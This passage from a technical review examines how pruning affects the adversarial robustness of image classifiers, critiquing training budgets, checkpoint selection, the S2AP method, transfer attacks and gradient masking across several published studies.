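HYDRA gets 20 more epochs of training than magnitude pruning. The simplest correction is to run magnitude pruning twice, with 100 and with 120 epochs of fine-tuning, and report the better result on held-out images. Running it only with 120 epochs could put it at a disadvantage, because too much adversarial training can hurt the result.

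A small network trained from scratch needs a larger correction, because each of its epochs takes less computation. Suppose the dense network needs F₁ multiplications per image and the pruned one F₂, with K₁ epochs of dense training and K₂ of fine-tuning. The small network can then train for

$$K_1 \cdot \frac{F_1}{F_2} + K_2$$

epochs for the same amount of computation. If pruning halves the multiplications and both stages take 100 epochs, the small network should get 300. A comparison that gives it only 100 epochs makes pruning look better than it is.

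Epochs are also a poor measure of computation when methods train with different attacks. Training with ten-step PGD takes about eleven gradient calculations per batch, ten for the attack and one for the weights, while training with a single-step attack takes two. Papers should therefore report running time on the same hardware as well as epochs.

The training budget should also include tuning. Sehwag and colleagues used the same training settings for all networks and, to keep the comparison fair, did not tune HYDRA further. If they had tuned only HYDRA, some of its lead would have come from the tuning.

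### Dense networks and retained robustness

In their benchmark, Piras and colleagues also tested the dense networks that five of the methods start from. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the dense networks' robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 43.50% to 49.48%. That six-point range is wider than the 4.3-point range of the five pruned networks at 90% sparsity.

One way to allow for this is to compare retained robustness, each pruned network's robust accuracy as a share of its dense network's.

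| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | Retained | 99% sparsity | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 44.42 | 43.68 | 98% | 37.21 | 84% |
| MAD | 43.50 | 41.10 | 94% | 29.26 | 67% |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 92% | 38.80 | 83% |
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 92% | 45.50 | 92% |
| PwoA | 49.48 | 45.35 | 92% | 28.95 | 59% |

At 90% sparsity, this nearly reverses the ranking. HARP and PwoA have the most robust pruned networks, but they started from the best dense network and lost about four points each, while RADMM lost less than one. The ratios for HYDRA, HARP and PwoA are too close to rank, because sampling error alone can move each by more than a point.

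At 99% sparsity, HARP leads on both measures. The same is true on VGG-16, where HARP retains 93% of its dense network's robustness, compared with 83% for HYDRA, 75% for RADMM, 64% for MAD and 34% for PwoA. HARP's advantage at this sparsity therefore does not come from its better starting point.

Retained robustness is also biased in favor of methods that start from a poor dense network. Fine-tuning adds training, so it can improve an undertrained network and hide some of the damage from pruning. HYDRA's VGG-16 at 90% sparsity retains 102% of the dense network's robust accuracy (43.81% against 42.78%). Pruning, the extra epochs or both may have caused the gain. To find out, a researcher would have to train the dense network further on the same schedule as the pruned one.

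A user also cares more about the final network than about how much it lost in pruning. On ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, MAD retains slightly more of its dense network's robustness than HARP does, but its pruned network is 4.3 points less robust. If every method starts from the same dense network, ranking by retained robustness and ranking by final robustness give the same order, because all the scores are divided by the same number.

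### Why longer fine-tuning can hurt

In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off, so researchers often train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, lowering the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept decreasing.

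They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. The final figure is an average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best | Final | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

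An earlier apparent advance in adversarial training came from the choice of checkpoint. The TRADES variant had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, well above the usual figure for standard adversarial training, but this was measured at an early checkpoint. Standard adversarial training reached 56.8% when Rice and colleagues stopped it early too. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

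A pruning paper can make the same mistake by reporting its own method at its best checkpoint and a competing method at the end of training. Fine-tuning is usually adversarial training, so it can also overfit. Giving each method the same number of epochs does not fully solve the problem, because 100 epochs may take one network well past its peak and leave another still improving.

The schedule also affects how high the peak is. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules in place of sudden drops, but all of them still led to overfitting and none reached as high a peak. Other remedies, such as stronger weight decay and altered training images, worked no better than stopping early.

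To stop early, a researcher needs images that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Rice and colleagues chose checkpoints on the test set in this comparison, as was done for the TRADES result, which makes scores slightly too high. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each test score has a standard error of half a point. If the errors were independent, the highest score would be about 0.9 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller, but it grows with the number of checkpoints tried.

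The safest way to compare methods is therefore to set aside a tenth of the training images, measure robust accuracy on them after each epoch, and use that accuracy to pick every method's checkpoint. Also reporting the score after the last epoch shows how much each method overfits. This matters especially in comparisons with the dense network, since Chen and colleagues found that sparse networks lose less robust accuracy at the end of training.

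### A recent claim: S2AP

S2AP, which Piras and colleagues proposed in 2025, is an addition to methods that learn a score for each weight, such as HARP and HYDRA. If many scores lie close to the cutoff for the top k, a tiny change can swap some of the weights that stay for others. Piras and colleagues argue that this makes the choice of mask unstable and costs robustness, so they look for scores that still work well after a small harmful shift:

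$$\min_{s} \; \max_{\|z_l\| \le \gamma \|s_l\|} \; \text{adversarial loss}\big(\theta \odot M(s+z,\,k)\big)$$

Here s is the list of scores, z is the shift, and M(s + z, k) is the mask that keeps the k highest shifted scores. The limit applies to each layer l separately. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, γ is 0.001, so the shift can be at most a thousandth of the size of the layer's scores. For each batch of images, S2AP does the following:

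1. Make adversarial images for the current pruned network.
2. Shift the scores in the direction that raises the loss on these images, and shrink the shift in any layer where it exceeds the limit.
3. Work out how the loss responds to the scores at this worse point, use that to update them, and then undo the shift.

S2AP also changes fine-tuning. It applies the same idea to the remaining weights, shifting them in a harmful direction before each update. This technique, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), comes from earlier work on making dense networks more robust.

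The 2025 reruns of HARP and HYDRA without S2AP compare the two methods much more fairly than the benchmark does, because both started from the same dense networks and used the same training recipe of 20 epochs of pruning and 100 of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HARP led by 2.7 points at 90% sparsity, 5.3 at 95% and 6.1 at 99%.

HARP's lead depends on the network and the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-4, it was only 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4 points. On SVHN, HYDRA did better in eight of twelve settings, including all four with ResNet-18.

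The next table shows the gain from adding S2AP to HARP on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The scores before fine-tuning come from applying the mask to the dense network's weights without further training.

| Sparsity | HARP, before / after | HARP with S2AP, before / after | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.88 / 48.86 | 49.55 / 50.10 | +0.67 | +1.24 |
| 90% | 49.42 / 49.47 | 49.60 / 50.34 | +0.18 | +0.87 |
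| 95% | 49.04 / 48.29 | 48.43 / 49.50 | −0.61 | +1.21 |
| 99% | 40.99 / 42.24 | 41.86 / 42.98 | +0.87 | +0.74 |

To judge whether such gains could be chance, we can compare them with the variation between runs. If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over r runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{r}}$$

If each method was run three times, a difference should exceed about 2.8 standard errors before we rule out chance. After fine-tuning at 90% sparsity, the two methods have standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.33 points, so the standard error of their difference is 0.24 points. The gain of 0.87 points is 3.7 times that. At 95% sparsity, the gain of 1.21 points is 3.3 times its standard error, so both gains are probably real.

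Before fine-tuning, the standard deviations are all above 0.7 points, so neither difference (+0.18 or −0.61 points) is distinguishable from zero. At these two sparsities, there is therefore no evidence that S2AP found a better mask for HARP, and its different fine-tuning may account for the whole gain. HYDRA's gain of 1.26 points at 95% sparsity is even weaker evidence. HYDRA's results vary more between runs, so this gain is only 1.3 times its standard error, and before fine-tuning it was 0.06 points.

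A direct test would combine each mask with each kind of fine-tuning. Piras and colleagues report the original mask with ordinary fine-tuning and the S2AP mask with AWP, but not the original mask with AWP, which is needed to compare the two masks under the same training. They also compare S2AP with a version that perturbs the weights during the mask search. S2AP scores 1.5 to 2.9 points higher before fine-tuning, but this version is a weak baseline, because perturbing the weights gave lower scores than leaving HARP and HYDRA unchanged.

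The evidence for S2AP's masks is stronger across all the CIFAR-10 results. Before fine-tuning, S2AP improved robust accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons, with a median gain of about 0.7 points. Its largest gains were on VGG-16, where it raised HARP's accuracy at 99% sparsity from 24.2% to 36.4%, but that 12-point lead shrank to 0.7 points after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can evidently remove most of the difference between a poor mask and a better one, so a score before fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict the final result either.

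S2AP also had two smaller advantages in these tests. Piras and colleagues tried six values of γ for each network and dataset and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy. If all six values are equally good, the highest of their noisy scores is on average 1.3 standard deviations too high. For masks at 90% sparsity, that would be about 0.9 points, although the bias disappears if the reported scores come from fresh runs.

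S2AP's second advantage is extra computation. It made the pruning stage 6% to 23% longer, based on the reported running times. The reported percentages for CIFAR-10 and SVHN are slightly lower because they divide by the longer time. These times exclude fine-tuning, which lasts five times as many epochs as pruning and also needs extra calculations for AWP. A comparison with equal budgets would give the original methods the same additional time.

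### Fine-tuning that lowers robustness

The S2AP experiments also show how often fine-tuning fails to help. The table gives robust accuracy before and after fine-tuning for the original methods at 95% sparsity.

| Network and dataset | HARP, before → after | HYDRA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.04 → 48.29 | 45.55 → 42.95 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 40.21 → 44.74 | 31.81 → 40.75 |
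| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 49.07 → 50.57 | 46.97 → 49.22 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 41.66 → 38.16 | 44.53 → 40.53 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 46.51 → 49.16 | 42.43 → 45.95 |
| WideResNet-28-4, SVHN | 41.69 → 31.66 | 48.01 → 43.99 |

VGG-16 gained between 2.7 and 8.9 points, but ResNet-18 became less robust on both datasets. HYDRA's ResNet-18 lost 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, which helped widen HARP's lead at this sparsity from 3.5 points after the mask search to 5.3 after fine-tuning.

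The largest loss was ten points, for HARP's WideResNet-28-4 on SVHN. In 2020, Sehwag and colleagues noticed a smaller loss when they fine-tuned HYDRA at 99% sparsity with the same architecture and dataset. They suspected the cause was a mismatch between the low learning rate at the end of pruning and the higher one at the start of fine-tuning, and expected further tuning to help.

Robust overfitting is another likely cause. On SVHN, the dense WideResNet-28-4 had 42.35% robust accuracy. HYDRA's mask raised this to 48.01% without changing any of the remaining weights, and fine-tuning then lowered it to 43.99%. This would make sense if the dense network had overfitted, the mask had removed some of the overfitting, and fine-tuning had brought it back. Measuring robust accuracy after each epoch would show whether it peaked early.

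Barsbey and colleagues found a similar problem with structured pruning. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10, pruned whole filters from each layer, and fine-tuned until accuracy on held-out images stopped improving. As they pruned more, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, and the gap between the two was wider after fine-tuning than before. This happened with adversarial fine-tuning as well as with fine-tuning on clean images only, where it is unsurprising because nothing in the training preserves robustness.

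Barsbey and colleagues' explanation is that compression concentrates a layer's strength in a few directions. A layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the largest amount limits how much it can amplify an attack. Suppose one layer stretches two directions by 5 each, and another stretches them by 7 and 1. The squares sum to 50 in both, but the second layer can amplify an attacker's change sevenfold and the first only fivefold. The researchers found that attacks on highly compressible networks line up with the few strongest directions.

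They treat fine-tuning after pruning as another cause of this imbalance. This part of the explanation is less certain than the loss of robustness itself, because overfitting would produce a similar pattern. Half of the images in their adversarial fine-tuning were clean, which favours clean accuracy more than fully adversarial fine-tuning would. They also removed filters, so the result may not apply to pruning single weights.

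A pruning paper should report robust accuracy both immediately after pruning and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning lowers that accuracy, the researcher should try a lower learning rate or fewer epochs for every method, including the baselines.

### Variation between runs and between recipes

Small standard deviations can give false confidence because they measure how much results vary when a researcher repeats one recipe, not how much they would change under another reasonable recipe. For HARP's ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 45.50% in the benchmark to 42.24% in 2025. That drop is 25 times the standard deviation of 0.13 points that Piras and colleagues report. The dense network's robust accuracy barely changed, from 49.48% to 49.36%, so the cause must lie in the pruning or fine-tuning. Even HARP with S2AP did worse in this setting than plain HARP had done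 in the benchmark.

A more robust dense network doesn't guarantee a more robust pruned one. HYDRA's dense VGG-16 was 2.3 points more robust in 2025 than in the benchmark, but its pruned networks were 0.7 to 2.3 points less robust at all three sparsities.

Some of the SVHN results suggest that variation within a recipe is larger than the standard deviations indicate. HYDRA's WideResNet-28-4 scored 36.29% at 90% sparsity and 43.99% at 95%, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.65. Halving the number of remaining weights is unlikely to have added almost eight points. With S2AP, the same network gained 11.2 points at 99% sparsity and lost 5.1 at 95%. Averaging several runs does not remove an effect that all of them share, such as a dense network that happened to be poor or a learning rate that suits only some sparsities.

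Researchers can measure part of this variation by training several dense networks with different random seeds and pruning each one with both methods. The following robust accuracies are invented:

| Dense network | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1 | 44.3 | 0.8 |
| Second | 46.9 | 46.0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 44.2 | 43.6 | 0.6 |

Method A leads by 0.77 points on average. The three differences between the methods have a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, so the standard error of the lead is 0.15/√3, or 0.09, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating the six scores as unrelated would raise the standard error to 1.07 points and make the lead look like chance, because it would include the variation from the dense networks, which is most of the total and is shared by both methods.

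The ranking of HARP and HYDRA on VGG-16 at 90% sparsity reversed between the benchmark and the 2025 tests, so a lead under one training recipe may not hold under another. The researcher can check this by repeating the comparison with a second training loss or fine-tuning schedule.

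## Checking claims that pruning alone makes a network robust

In most of the comparisons so far, adversarial training made the dense network robust, and pruning could preserve or lose that robustness. Some researchers also claim that removing weights makes a network more robust even if it has only trained on clean images. This gain would require little computation, because ordinary training takes far less than adversarial training.

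An ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy before pruning. Sehwag and colleagues' VGG-16, for example, had 0%. They found a robust subnetwork inside it, but they used adversarial images to guide the search, so the result is not evidence that pruning alone makes a network robust.

### Gains under a single-step attack

In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) trained three networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. They removed filters, whole layers or both, then fine-tuned for 200 epochs, again on clean images. Their only gradient-based attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, here of 8/255. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy under FGSM after pruning.

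| Network | Filters removed | Layers removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | +3.68 | +3.20 | +0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.64 | +1.44 | +1.05 |
| VGG16 | −2.21 | – | – |

They also compared five criteria for choosing which filters to remove from ResNet56. The gains ranged from 3.00 to 4.29 points, and 4.29 is the largest they report. Removing the filters with the smallest weights gained 3.75 points, so the choice of criterion made little difference.

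The 200 extra epochs don't fully explain the gain. When Jordao and Pedrini trained the pruned ResNet56 from scratch instead, it still gained 3.64 points with one training length and 1.64 with another. But the two gains differ by two points, so training length can matter about as much as pruning.

Piras and colleagues object in their survey that a single-step attack makes the evaluation potentially unreliable. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, an ordinary dense ResNet-50 classified 65.1% of images correctly under single-step FGSM at 8/255, but 5.7% under ten-step PGD at the same perturbation size. A gain of four points under FGSM may therefore come entirely from images that the network would misclassify after a few more attack steps.

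### Direct attacks and reused examples

A direct attack uses the pruned network's own gradients to make adversarial images. A transfer attack takes less compute and tests the pruned network on saved adversarial images made for the dense network.

Reusing adversarial examples made for the dense network can make the pruned network look robust when it isn't. The attack pushed each image across the dense network's decision boundary, often by only a small margin. Pruning and fine-tuning move the boundary slightly, so some of these images end up back on the correct side. A different small change to the same image might still fool the pruned network, but reusing the old examples doesn't test for that.

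Jordao and Pedrini ran both kinds of test with FGSM. Each row below gives the accuracy of two versions of ResNet56 on one set of adversarial examples.

| Network used to make the examples | Dense ResNet56 | Pruned ResNet56 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet56 | 21.60 | 32.73 |
| Pruned ResNet56 | 33.91 | 25.28 |
| Dense MobileNetV2 | 70.28 | 70.25 |

In the first row, pruning appears to add 11.1 points, three times the 3.7-point gain under direct attack (25.28% against 21.60%). In the second row, the dense network appears 8.6 points more robust. Each network does better on examples made for the other. In the third row, where the examples come from an unrelated network, the two score the same. Jordao and Pedrini take the higher transfer scores as further evidence that pruning helps, but the second and third rows contradict this.

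Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) also reused adversarial examples in a larger benchmark, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*. They gave four networks ordinary training on CIFAR-10, removed 10% to 50% of the filters, and fine-tuned the pruned networks. They then ran seven attacks on the dense networks and tested the pruned networks on the resulting images. They concluded that pruning neither improves nor seriously harms robustness.

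The attack settings make this conclusion hard to assess. PGD and APGD could change pixels by up to 0.3 of the pixel range (about 77/255), nearly ten times the usual limit. ResNet50 scored 7.8% under PGD before pruning and 7.1% to 8.3% after the filters with the smallest L2 norms were removed, all below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Almost any network fails under such large changes, so the test could hardly detect a difference in robustness between networks.

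The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that fools the network, had the opposite problem. It left the dense networks with 67% to 72% accuracy, probably because Vora and colleagues allowed it only ten iterations. They offer another explanation, that the examples came from a stand-in network trained in a similar way, in which case even the dense networks may not have faced a direct attack. Piras and colleagues call the selection of attacks proper, but well-chosen attacks can still make a poor test if their settings are wrong.

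Results from a single reused set can be misleading. DenseNet121 scored 4.5% under APGD before pruning. After pruning with a criterion based on the geometric median of the filters, it scored 18.6% at a pruning target of 10% and 3.9% at a target of 20%. With two other criteria, the score at 10% was about 4%. A researcher who tested only the network that scored 18.6% would have reported a gain of 14 points.

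The benchmark supports a narrower conclusion, that someone who has only the dense network, perhaps because its developer published it, can often fool the pruned version too, at least with large changes to the image.

### Small gains under direct attack

In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) attacked each pruned network directly. They trained four architectures on clean images and tried nine pruning methods, which removed weights, filters or smaller blocks called kernels, at random or by magnitude. They repeatedly halved the number of remaining weights or structures and retrained after each round.

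The tests used three attacks. PGD, with 40 steps, limited the change to each pixel value, Carlini–Wagner limited the overall size of the change, and Brendel–Bethge limited the number of pixels changed. The table shows a ResNet18's accuracy under PGD after magnitude pruning of single weights across the whole network. The dataset was Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| PGD limit | Dense | 50% sparsity | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
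|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125/255 | 74.61 | 75.00 | 75.23 | 74.61 | 72.19 |
| 0.25/255 | 68.52 | 69.53 | 69.53 | 67.89 | 62.66 |
| 0.5/255 | 55.23 | 56.88 | 56.25 | 52.42 | 42.81 |
| 1/255 | 34.77 | 37.73 | 34.69 | 25.78 | 15.78 |

At 50% sparsity, the pruned network was more robust at all four limits, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Across all three attacks, it was more robust in nine of twelve tests, and the average gain over all twelve was 1.4 points. Most of the benefit was gone at 75% sparsity. At 93.75%, accuracy under the strongest PGD attack had fallen by more than half, although clean accuracy was still slightly above the dense network's (86.0% against 85.6%).

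Merkle and colleagues measured these gains by testing ResNet18 on only 256 images and averaging five runs, so each score comes from 1,280 predictions. The three-point gain amounts to 38 more correct predictions, and the smallest gain to five. A single network's score near 35% on 256 images has a standard error of 3 points. The error in the difference should be smaller if both networks were tested on the same images, but we cannot tell by how much without results for each image.

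The pruned networks also had more training than the dense one, because each round of pruning ended with retraining. At 50% sparsity, clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points, which extra training alone might explain. Some of the gain under attack could have the same cause.

Merkle and colleagues write that gradient masking "is not an issue in the pruning setting", but they report no test of this. Their results give a reason to test it. Some heavily pruned networks were more robust than the dense network under the Carlini–Wagner attack, while heavy pruning considerably reduced robustness under PGD. Both results may be right, because the two attacks limit different kinds of change to the input, but the Carlini–Wagner result could also mean that the attack worked less well on those pruned networks.

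### Why the studies disagree

Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed eight papers on pruning and robustness. Two of them, by Guo and others (2018) and by Jordao and Pedrini, found that pruning without adversarial training improves robustness. As contrary evidence, the review lists an unpublished 2018 study by Wang, Ding and others and the 2019 paper that introduced ATMC.

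Pavlitska and colleagues point out that both positive studies retrained their networks after pruning and that neither used PGD. Wang, Ding and others did use PGD, and neither their dense network nor their pruned one withstood it.

The missing PGD results can't explain the whole disagreement, however. Guo et al. found that pruning helped and Wang, Ding et al. found that it hurt, though both used FGSM. Merkle et al., whose work the review does not cover, also found small gains under PGD. Retraining could plausibly explain some of the conflict, because most networks in the reviewed studies were more robust when retrained after pruning.

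Pavlitska and colleagues find fairly consistently that once pruning passes a critical level, robustness falls first and clean accuracy falls later. Studies that stop at different sparsities can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

Studies also disagree because they compare pruned networks with different baselines. A pruned network may be more robust than a small dense network of the same size but less robust than the large network it came from. Only the comparison with the large network tests whether removing weights improves robustness.

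### Two results from 2026

*Domain-Aware Pruning* reports by far the largest gains. The method is meant to help a network recognise objects in unfamiliar styles of image, such as cartoons after training on photographs and paintings. It freezes the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 and learns which ones to keep, with no fine-tuning. It favours weights that training on each of the different styles would adjust in the same direction.

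The researchers used FGSM and PGD with five or ten steps to attack the dense network and an 80%-sparse version of it. The table gives accuracy under PGD on PACS for the styles used in training.

| PGD limit | Dense | 80% sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 10.3 |
| 1/255 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 20.0 |
| 2/255 | 35.5 | 69.3 | 33.8 |
| 4/255 | 15.7 | 40.7 | 25.0 |
| 8/255 | 5.7 | 12.4 | 6.8 |

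The gains were smaller for unseen styles. They reached 21.9 points at 2/255 and disappeared at 8/255, where both networks scored about 4%. On OfficeHome, the second dataset, the largest gain was 15.4 points. Under FGSM, no gain on either dataset exceeded 9.1 points.

In the PACS table, the sparse network's score at each limit is within about five points of the dense network's score at half that limit. For example, the sparse network scored 40.7% at 4/255 and the dense one scored 35.5% at 2/255. Pruning may have made the network about half as sensitive to small changes or made PGD about half as effective, but we can't determine which from these scores.

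The researchers hypothesize that weights sensitive to style may also be the ones that attacks exploit, so removing them gives a smoother loss. They note that sensitivity to style is distinct from sensitivity to attacks. They didn't attack a network pruned by another criterion, or a dense network with as much additional training, so the gain might have come from the long mask search, which ran for up to 100,000 steps, instead of from the choice of weights.

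Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, found no such gain. They tested two small networks that use electrical brain activity (EEG) to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. They pruned the smallest weights across the whole network, fine-tuned, and attacked each pruned network directly, using PGD with 20 steps and five random restarts. The perturbation limit below is 0.005 in units of the standardised signal, so it isn't comparable with limits for images.

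| Network | Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 0% | 57.39 | 22.83 |
| EEGNet | 30% | 57.47 | 23.06 |
| EEGNet | 50% | 58.38 | 23.60 |
| EEGNet | 70% | 25.96 | 24.01 |
| ShallowConvNet | 0% | 57.73 | 42.39 |
| ShallowConvNet | 50% | 57.47 | 42.12 |

At 50% sparsity, accuracy under PGD rose by 0.8 points on EEGNet and fell by 0.3 points on ShallowConvNet. The 70%-sparse EEGNet had the highest accuracy under attack of the EEGNet models, but its clean accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the attack had little accuracy left to remove. It kept 92% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 40% for the dense network. Reporting only this ratio could make a broken network look robust.

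Rehman and Shafique also measured how well reused examples work, with a quantity they call transfer efficiency:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy on reused examples}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under direct attack}}$$

A value of 1 means that reused examples lower accuracy as much as a direct attack. The value was 0.897 for examples made on the dense ShallowConvNet and reused on the 50%-sparse one. The direct attack lowered the sparse network's accuracy by 15.35 points, so the reused examples lowered it by about 13.8 points, to 43.7%. Judged by the reused examples, the sparse network would appear 1.3 points more robust than the dense one, although it is 0.3 points less robust under direct attack.

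A difference in input gradients may explain this. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of the dense and sparse versions of ShallowConvNet was 0.901, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. An attack that follows the dense network's gradient therefore moves in a slightly different direction from the sparse network's gradient.

Neither 2026 paper reports a test with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. This matters more for *Domain-Aware Pruning*, which claims a gain in robustness that might disappear under a stronger attack. Rehman and Shafique claim no gain, and in a pilot test their PGD results were the same after 10, 20 and 50 steps. A stronger attack could still reveal a difference between their networks. Their result also covers only one dataset and magnitude pruning.

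### Telling a real gain from masked gradients

Adversarial examples reused from the dense network are a poor measure of the pruned network's robustness, but they are useful for detecting masked gradients. A direct attack uses more information about the pruned network, so it should fool that network more often than the reused examples do. If it fools the network less often, the direct attack has failed, and masked gradients are a likely cause. If it fools the network more often, that is reassuring but doesn't prove that the direct attack was strong, because both attacks may be weak.

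| | Jordao and Pedrini | Merkle and colleagues | *Domain-Aware Pruning* | Rehman and Shafique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most steps in FGSM or PGD | 1 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Direct attack on the pruned network | yes | yes | not specified | yes |
| Comparison with reused examples | yes | no | no | yes |
| AutoAttack | no | no | no | no |

The direct attack did more damage in both studies that made the comparison, so their results show no sign of masked gradients. However, Jordao and Pedrini's single-step attack is still weak.

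For *Domain-Aware Pruning*, the fall to 12.4% at 8/255 rules out complete masking on most images, because PGD did find successful changes there. It doesn't rule out a PGD attack that needs more steps on the sparse network than on the dense one. Three further tests would help:

1. Run PGD directly on both networks with 10, 50 and 200 steps and several step sizes. A real gain would level off above zero, while a gain from slow progress would keep shrinking.
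2. Run AutoAttack at 1/255 and 2/255, where the reported gains are large. At 8/255 both networks are already close to failure, so a test at the usual limit would reveal little.
3. Use a tuned minimum-norm attack to compare the smallest successful change for each image. If the sparse network is really half as sensitive, that change should be about twice as large on a typical image.

These tests can show that a gain in robustness is real, but not that pruning caused it. Showing the cause requires comparing the pruned network with a dense network given the same extra training, and with a second pruned network that uses a random or magnitude-based mask.

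### The case for a small real effect

There is a sound theoretical reason why pruning might help. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and an attacker changes the input by δ. Then

$$\|W\delta\|_\infty \le \left(\max_i \sum_j |W_{ij}|\right) \|\delta\|_\infty$$

Setting a weight to zero can never increase the sum of the absolute weights leading to an output. If an output has weights 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, whose absolute values sum to 1, changing each input by at most 8/255 can move the output by up to 8/255. Without the smallest weight, the output can move by only 7.2/255.

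*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) makes a related argument for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error. It proves that pruning alone can only improve certified robustness. In practice, robustness doesn't improve steadily, because training after pruning can make the remaining weights larger. In experiments with a simulated hopping robot, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights had been removed, and then performance without an attack began to fall.

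A guarantee of this kind limits how far the output can move, but a classifier also needs a clear gap between the score of the correct class and the scores of the others. Pruning can shrink that gap as well. For example, an attack could never change the answer of a network with no weights left, but the network would be useless because it would give the same answer for every input.

The benefit might also disappear at high sparsity. Pruning reduces the overall size of a layer's weights, which lowers the limit on how much the layer can amplify an attack. But Barsbey and colleagues link structured compression to an uneven distribution of strength, which can raise that limit again.

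Merkle and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence that pruning alone improves robustness, because they used a direct, multi-step attack and repeated each experiment five times. Their results suggest a gain of perhaps one to three points at 50% sparsity, for input changes of up to 1/255. A researcher could check this by repeating the comparison on several thousand images with AutoAttack and training the dense network for as long as the pruned one. Even if the gain is real, pruning would not replace adversarial training, which protects networks against changes eight times as large.
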